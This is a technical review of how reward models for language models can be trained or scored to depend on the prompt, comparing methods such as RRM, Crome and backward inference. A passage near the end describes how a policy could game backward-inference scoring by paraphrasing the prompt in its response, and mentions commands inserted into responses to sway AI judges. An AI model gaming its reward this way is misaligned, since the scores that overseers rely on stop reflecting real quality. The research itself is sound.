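Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that use no look-alike prompts, because they didn't want to train on the format of their own test. One, ConvexDA, changes the training data. For each preference pair, a program swaps words in the responses for synonyms to produce five new versions. SimCSE turns each version into a vector, and a standard compression method reduces the vector to two numbers, making it a point on a plane. The program then picks a version at a corner of the smallest convex shape around the points, and this version replaces the original in the training data. Using one version instead of all five keeps the amount of computation needed for training the same.

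Their other remedy, RewardFusion, changes how a trained model computes its scores. It retrieves training examples whose text, prompt and response together, has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the text it has to score. The final score is a weighted average over the original text and the retrieved ones, with the similarities *s<sub>j</sub>* as weights:

$$r_{\text{fused}}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j s_j\,r(x_j,y_j)}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

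Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on examples in the Contrast Instructions format, drawn from the training portions of the four datasets. The table gives average percentages.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| RewardFusion only | 55.6 | 53.2 | – |
| ConvexDA only | 56.5 | 53.7 | – |
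| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 |
| Contrast fine-tuning | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 | – |

ConvexDA never edits the prompt. Both responses in a reworded pair answer the same prompt, so a network that ignores the prompt can fit the new pairs as easily as the old ones. The method may have helped by reducing the network's reliance on particular words, which would shrink the response-only gap and allow a small matching part to determine more of the rankings. That wouldn't explain the rise in instruction consistency, where the response-only part cancels out.

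RewardFusion could even hide a change of meaning. If two texts have the same response and their prompts differ by only one word, their similarity may well be above 0.95. The average would then mix the score for the response paired with the right prompt and the score for the same response paired with the wrong one.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, also perturbs responses and leaves the prompt unchanged. It uses fixed rules to neutralise the formatting, wordiness and tone of the preferred response, then measures how much that response's score margin over the rejected one changes. Pairs with large changes receive less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. This raised a four-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard items of the benchmark RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality. Computing the weights only once, before training,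 lowered overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, whereas recomputing them during training raised it to 73.1%. Like ConvexDA, the method does not directly train the network to use the prompt.

Contrast fine-tuning does give one. Let *g* be the margin of response a over response b, and suppose the network gives the same margin under both colour prompts. The losses for the two comparisons then add up to

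$$-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)\;\ge\;2\log 2\approx 1.39,$$

with equality when *g* is zero. Without using the prompt, the network can't do better on such items than by treating the two responses as equal.

Shen and colleagues call the gains unfair because the training and test items have the same format. Even with that advantage, the training closed only a little over a third of the gap in response consistency between ordinarily trained reward models and people. The reward models may have had too few examples or too little capacity, or the automatically matched pairs may have been too noisy. Still, the policy whose answers people found more useful was trained with a reward model that had been trained this way.

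### Borrowing responses from unrelated prompts

Liu and colleagues build their extra training pairs from an existing dataset. For each example, they draw two others at random and add their four responses to the example's own two. These six candidate responses to the example's prompt form 15 pairs. One is the original pair. Eight combine one of the prompt's own responses with one from another example, and the prompt's own response is labelled as better even if people had rejected it in the original pair. The remaining six contain only responses from the other examples and are labelled as ties.

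This produces 14 new pairs for every original, but many are too easy for the network to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these to about 700,000 originals gave 2.4 million pairs, so the ordinary model was wrong by that much on roughly a third of the pairs they checked. Their reward model reads both responses at once and predicts which is better, so it can easily express a tie as a probability of 0.5.

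The new pairs greatly reduced the preference for length. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 samples on AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark compares responses with GPT-4's and can correct the win rate for length. The average chosen response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the corrected win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. With DPO, the corrected rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

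Ties, which mark irrelevant responses as equal, contributed little of this benefit. Without them, the DPO policy's corrected win rate was 51.7%, and its MT-Bench score was 8.44, slightly better than the 8.31 with them. Most of the benefit therefore came from pairs in which a relevant response beats an irrelevant one.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that their data remove the causal link from artifacts to preference labels. But the data still include the original pairs, and most of those favor the longer response. A network could fit every new label and still score longer responses higher whenever both responses are on topic. The proof doesn't rule this out, though the shorter responses in the experiments show that it mostly didn't happen.

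Two later papers include their own trained versions of RRM for comparison: *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows, for three sections of RewardBench, how many points RRM gained or lost compared with ordinary training.

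| Who trained it | Base network | Original pairs | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 700,000 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 300,000 | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 300,000 | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 70,000 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 70,000 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |

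Chat Hard improved in every row, while safety and reasoning rose in some rows and fell in others. Safety rose in three rows and fell in the last two. If the tie labels had removed a general tendency to score harmful text low, safety would be expected to fall in all five, so the losses may instead come from how Lu and colleagues adapted the method. Their reward model scores one response at a time and has no natural way to represent a tie, so they penalised the squared difference between the two scores. They also used far less data.

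RRM's labelling rule is sound only when the borrowed responses come from unrelated prompts. Suppose people rejected "red, green and blue" as an answer to prompt A, and the shuffle brings in "cyan, magenta and yellow" from a paraphrase of the same question. The rule would then mark the wrong answer as the winner. Random draws from a varied dataset rarely cause this error, but they rarely produce useful look-alikes either.

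### Borrowing prompts

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, adds two kinds of response pairs to the training data. For the first, a language model lists the attributes that matter for a task, such as factuality or relevance, and rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. For the second, it places pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated prompt and labels each pair a tie. Two of RRM's six ties have the same form, because both of their responses come from a single other example. Like RRM, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence.

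Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome beat their baselines by up to 5.4% in average RewardBench accuracy, 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also did better on reWordBench and in best-of-*n* selection. The labels depend on the language model that writes them, because a rewrite meant to change one attribute may change others too.

In the colour example, a language model asked to make response a less factual might well produce response b. Crome would then train the reward model to prefer a to b under prompt A and to score them equally under an unrelated question, such as one about train timetables. A reward model that always preferred a would get the tie wrong, so the reward model has to use the prompt. But it only has to distinguish a question about colours from one about something else. The training data never include b beating a under prompt B, so the reward model could still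 rank "cyan, magenta and yellow" first for the additive question.

### Preferences between prompts

*IOPO* (2024) uses prompts that are more similar to each other. Its method, input-output preference optimisation, trains on two prompts with different constraints and a response to each. The network learns both which response suits a prompt and which prompt suits a response. The method trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

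The two kinds of preference were about equally useful across four instruction-following benchmarks. Preferences between responses added 2.1% with Qwen2 7B and 1.28% with Llama 3.1 8B, and preferences between prompts added 1.5% and 1.4%. These benchmarks measure whether the policy obeys constraints, not whether the policy, used as an implicit reward model, would rank two existing responses correctly after a small edit to the prompt.

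The prompt offset also affects preferences between prompts. In an implicit reward model, the offset includes the term β log *Z*(*x*), which doesn't cancel in a comparison of two prompts. A loss built on the sum of the margins for both responses removes this term, as does the four-score sum *S*.

### Separating the two parts of a margin

Mao and colleagues first examined a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. When they replaced the prompts for pairs of responses in its training data with random ones, the margins between the paired scores stayed centred on their original values. This is compatible with the large score drops that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured under random prompts, because an unrelated prompt can lower both scores equally and leave the margin unchanged. But the models they tested also largely lost the ability to rank HelpSteer responses without the real prompt, so how much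 margins change with the prompt evidently depends on the model and the data.

Mao and colleagues' remedy starts by splitting each score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward. Because training uses only the margin between two responses' scores, they apply the split to the margin. The margin under prompt *x* is Δ(*x*), and its prompt-free part is Δ<sub>2</sub>. They must then find Δ<sub>2</sub> from the reward model's own scores.

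They convert every margin into a random preference label, which favours the first response with probability σ(margin). The label from the prompt-related part should share no information with the preference that remains when one averages over prompts. The label from the prompt-free part should contain nothing beyond that average preference. These conditions have a useless solution, in which one part is infinitely positive and the other infinitely negative, so that neither label ever varies and neither carries any information. Mao and colleagues exclude it by making the prompt-related label as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. A two-way label is most uncertain at a probability of one half, and this leads to the condition

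$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x)-\Delta_2\big)\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

This means that the margin, with its prompt-free part removed, should favour neither response on average. The equation's left side falls steadily as Δ<sub>2</sub> rises, so a program can find Δ<sub>2</sub> by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another network.

In the invented colour table, response b leads response a by 0.5 under prompt A and by 2.0 under prompt B. If both prompts count equally, the condition holds at Δ<sub>2</sub> = 1.25, because the remainders of −0.75 and +0.75 balance. This is the same response-only gap that the row and column means gave earlier. With more prompts the two methods diverge, because σ flattens out for large margins, which gives one extreme prompt much less influence on the condition than on the mean. For three prompts with margins of 0, 0 and 10, the mean is 3.3 but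 the condition gives 1.1.

In practice, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how probable it makes both responses, so a prompt that could never have produced them hardly matters. This avoids judging responses by absurd pairings, but it causes a problem when the responses are specific to one prompt. If only prompt A could plausibly have produced the two answers, nearly all the weight falls on A, and Δ<sub>2</sub> approaches 0.5, the full margin under A. The formula would then count the preference as prompt-free even if the network had used the prompt to arrive at it.

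Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free part of the score to decide when to train on each pair, rather than subtracting it. At every step, the program computes the prompt-free lead of the preferred response for a batch of pairs, sorts the batch into a low and a high group, and updates the network on the low group. Pairs in the high group go back into the pool for a limited number of later attempts. If the network scores the preferred response higher whatever the prompt, training on that pair would mostly strengthen that tendency. If it scores the rejected response higher whatever the prompt, an update helps whether it corrects that tendency or teaches the network to use the prompt.

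They tried this on two artificial datasets, with a one-billion-parameter reward model. In one dataset, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. Reordering the data raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%, although accuracy on Chat Hard rose only 1.3 points.

The other dataset comes close to a test of small changes of meaning. Mao and colleagues took half of an ordinary preference dataset and added a copy of each example with the labels reversed and one more sentence in the prompt. That sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the originally preferred response was the longer one, and the longest possible otherwise. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench. Reordered training gave 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training on the original examples alone.

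This recovery doesn't establish that the reward model learned to follow the extra sentence. RewardBench contains few such requests, and Mao and colleagues explain that their method prioritized the original examples, which were harder to learn. Some of the recovery could therefore come from training less on the reversed copies. More encouragingly, their plots show positive prompt-related margins for both the original and reversed examples. A direct test would count how often adding the sentence reverses the ranking of two new responses.

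On ordinary data, reordering beat both ordinary training and RRM. With Llama 3 8B, reordering averaged 82% on RewardBench, compared with 77% for RRM and 72% for ordinary training. With Mistral 7B, the averages were 75%, 70% and 66%, in the same order. Reordering's advantage over RRM was smaller for policies. After DPO, the length-corrected win rate was 40.6% with reordering, 39.5% with RRM and 30.5% with ordinary training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum of two parts may not describe every reward model, so they advise against using the prompt-related part alone as a score.

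### Recovering the prompt from the response

A reader should be able to work out a prompt from a response that answers it. Lu and colleagues turn this idea into a training signal. They collected 20,000 prompts, each with four responses from different sources, and trained a linear decoder to predict a vector for the prompt from features of the response. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a language model's internal state with a small number of active features, here 192. The four responses share the prompt's intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common.

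The decoder's squared error, *s*, measures how poorly a response reveals its prompt. With *c* for the preferred response and *d* for the rejected one, Lu and colleagues train the reward model on

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c-r_d)+k(s_c-s_d)\big),$$

where *k* sets the strength of the signal. If the preferred response reveals the prompt better, *s<sub>c</sub>* is smaller than *s<sub>d</sub>*, the added term is negative, and the reward model has to produce a larger margin to reach the same loss. If the rejected response reveals it better, a smaller margin will do. In effect the reward model learns its usual score minus *k* times the error.

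To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred responses, making half of them longer and half more flattering. A decoder trained on one response per prompt recovered the prompt better from the original than from the rewrite in 79.3% of cases. Training on four responses per prompt raised this to 87.7%, while training on four times as many prompts raised it to 83.3%. But all three decoders favored the preferred response over the rejected one in only 48% to 49% of cases, no better than chance.

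Both responses in a preference pair were written for the same prompt, so both tend to reveal it. The wrong answer "The subtractive primaries are red, green and blue" points to prompt A as clearly as the correct answer does. Lu and colleagues think the near-chance result suggests that their signal adds information missing from the labels, and they rely on the ordinary preference labels for correctness. They warn that the signal may reward responses that are on topic but false.

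Safety is another weak point. A refusal reveals little about a harmful request, while a harmful answer may reveal almost all of it. Lu and colleagues therefore turn the signal off when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one, as it did in about 7% of the training pairs. Their nine-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, though its overall RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% and its Chat Hard accuracy from 63.4% to 68.9%.

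Lu and colleagues also checked whether the reward model could detect mild drift from the topic. For each response, GPT-4o-mini wrote one longer version that kept to the question and another that strayed from it slightly. On general helpfulness prompts, the ordinary reward model preferred the version that kept to the question 50.0% of the time, and the new one 64.2%. This is a finer test than using a random prompt, but it changes the response rather than the prompt. It also used only about 100 responses in that category. When they used the two reward models to choose the best of eight samples, the plain win rate was the same to two decimal places, and the length-corrected rate was only 1.6 points higher with the new model.

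### Scoring by inferred prompts

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) use the same idea without training a reward model. They show a language model only the response and ask it to infer the prompt that most plausibly produced it. The score is the word overlap between the inferred and real prompts, measured by F1, which combines the share of inferred words that appear in the real prompt with the share of the real prompt's words that were recovered.

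Probability theory gives some support for working backwards. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log P(x\mid y)=\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y)+\log P(x).$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a single prompt, so ranking them by *P*(*x* | *y*) favours responses that the prompt makes more probable than they would otherwise be. The term log *P*(*y*) depends only on the response, and subtracting it removes any credit for being common or fluent text. A clumsy response that reveals its prompt can therefore score as well as a polished one, so backward inference comes close to the extreme of discarding the response-only part.

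Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models with eight billion parameters or fewer on four parts of RewardBench 2. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage, alongside results from the best of three ordinary ways of using the same models as judges. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Part of the benchmark | Best judging method | Backward inference |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3 | 59.6 |
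| Factuality | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 27.2 |
| Precise IF (exact instructions) | 18.0 | 23.3 |

Nearly all of the useful gain is on Focus. Elsewhere the method scores near chance, and it looks strong mainly because the small judges scored below chance. It also helps larger models little. Three commercial models from the Claude and GPT-4.1 families gained less than two points on Focus, where several trained reward models already score above 90%.

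Inferring the prompt from the response can still expose a wrong response if it would be right for another prompt. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a question asks which animal symbolises the United States, the response says pandas, and the inferred prompt asks about China. "Red, green and blue" might likewise lead a model to infer a question about additive colours. A response with an arithmetic slip usually wouldn't be right for another prompt. Someone who reads that 12 notebooks at 3 dollars each cost 38 dollars will still infer the right question.

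Word overlap can give a high score even when the model infers the wrong prompt. Suppose the real prompt is "What are the three primary colours in the subtractive colour models?" and a wrong response leads the model to infer the same question with "additive" in place of "subtractive". Ten of the eleven words match, so F1 is 0.91. If the correct response leads the model to infer "Name the subtractive primary colours", four of those five words appear in the real prompt, but F1 is only 0.50. The wrong response scores higher because word overlap gives "subtractive" no more weight than "the".

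Scores of this kind can nevertheless improve a policy. Wang and colleagues used scores from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to train a seven-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. The policy's average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with backward inference and to 63.5 with ordinary judging. The obvious way to exploit backward inference is to restate the prompt in the response. When Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the prompt into a rejected response, the method's accuracy fell, but it stayed above the accuracy of judges tested with inserted commands to choose the response. A policy that trains for long enough could find a more damaging version of the paraphrase attack. The method also can't handle refusals as it stands, so they left safety items out of the test.

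### How close the tests come to a small change of meaning

The methods act at different points, and most of their tests involve either unrelated prompts or general benchmarks.

| Method | What it changes | Closest test of a small change in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | Wording of training responses; averaging of scores | Contrast Instructions |
| Contrast fine-tuning | Adds look-alike prompts to the training data | Contrast Instructions |
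| RRM | Adds responses from random prompts | Chat Hard, in part |
| Crome | Adds rewritten responses and unrelated prompts | Chat Hard, in part |
| Input-output preference optimisation | Adds preferences between prompts | Instruction-following benchmarks, for the policy |
| Reordering by prompt-free margin | Order of the training pairs | An added sentence in the training prompts |
| Prompt decoder | Margin in the training loss | Responses that drift off topic |
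| Backward inference | How a model computes the score | Focus |

Only the methods of Shen and colleagues have scores on a test made of look-alike prompts. Chat Hard offers partial evidence for some of the other methods, because it includes the Neighbor items, whose wrong answers come from similar prompts. RRM's 14-point gain on Chat Hard amounts to 64 items, but the published totals don't separate out the Neighbor items, so they could account for most of the gain or very little of it.

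The two most direct approaches, contrast fine-tuning and preferences between prompts, both need neighbouring prompts whose better responses differ. Close neighbours make the task harder and more useful than randomly drawn prompts do, but their labels are more likely to be wrong, which is why Zeng and colleagues checked the Neighbor items by hand. Training sets would need the same check on a much larger scale, or a judge that can already distinguish such prompts well enough to do it.
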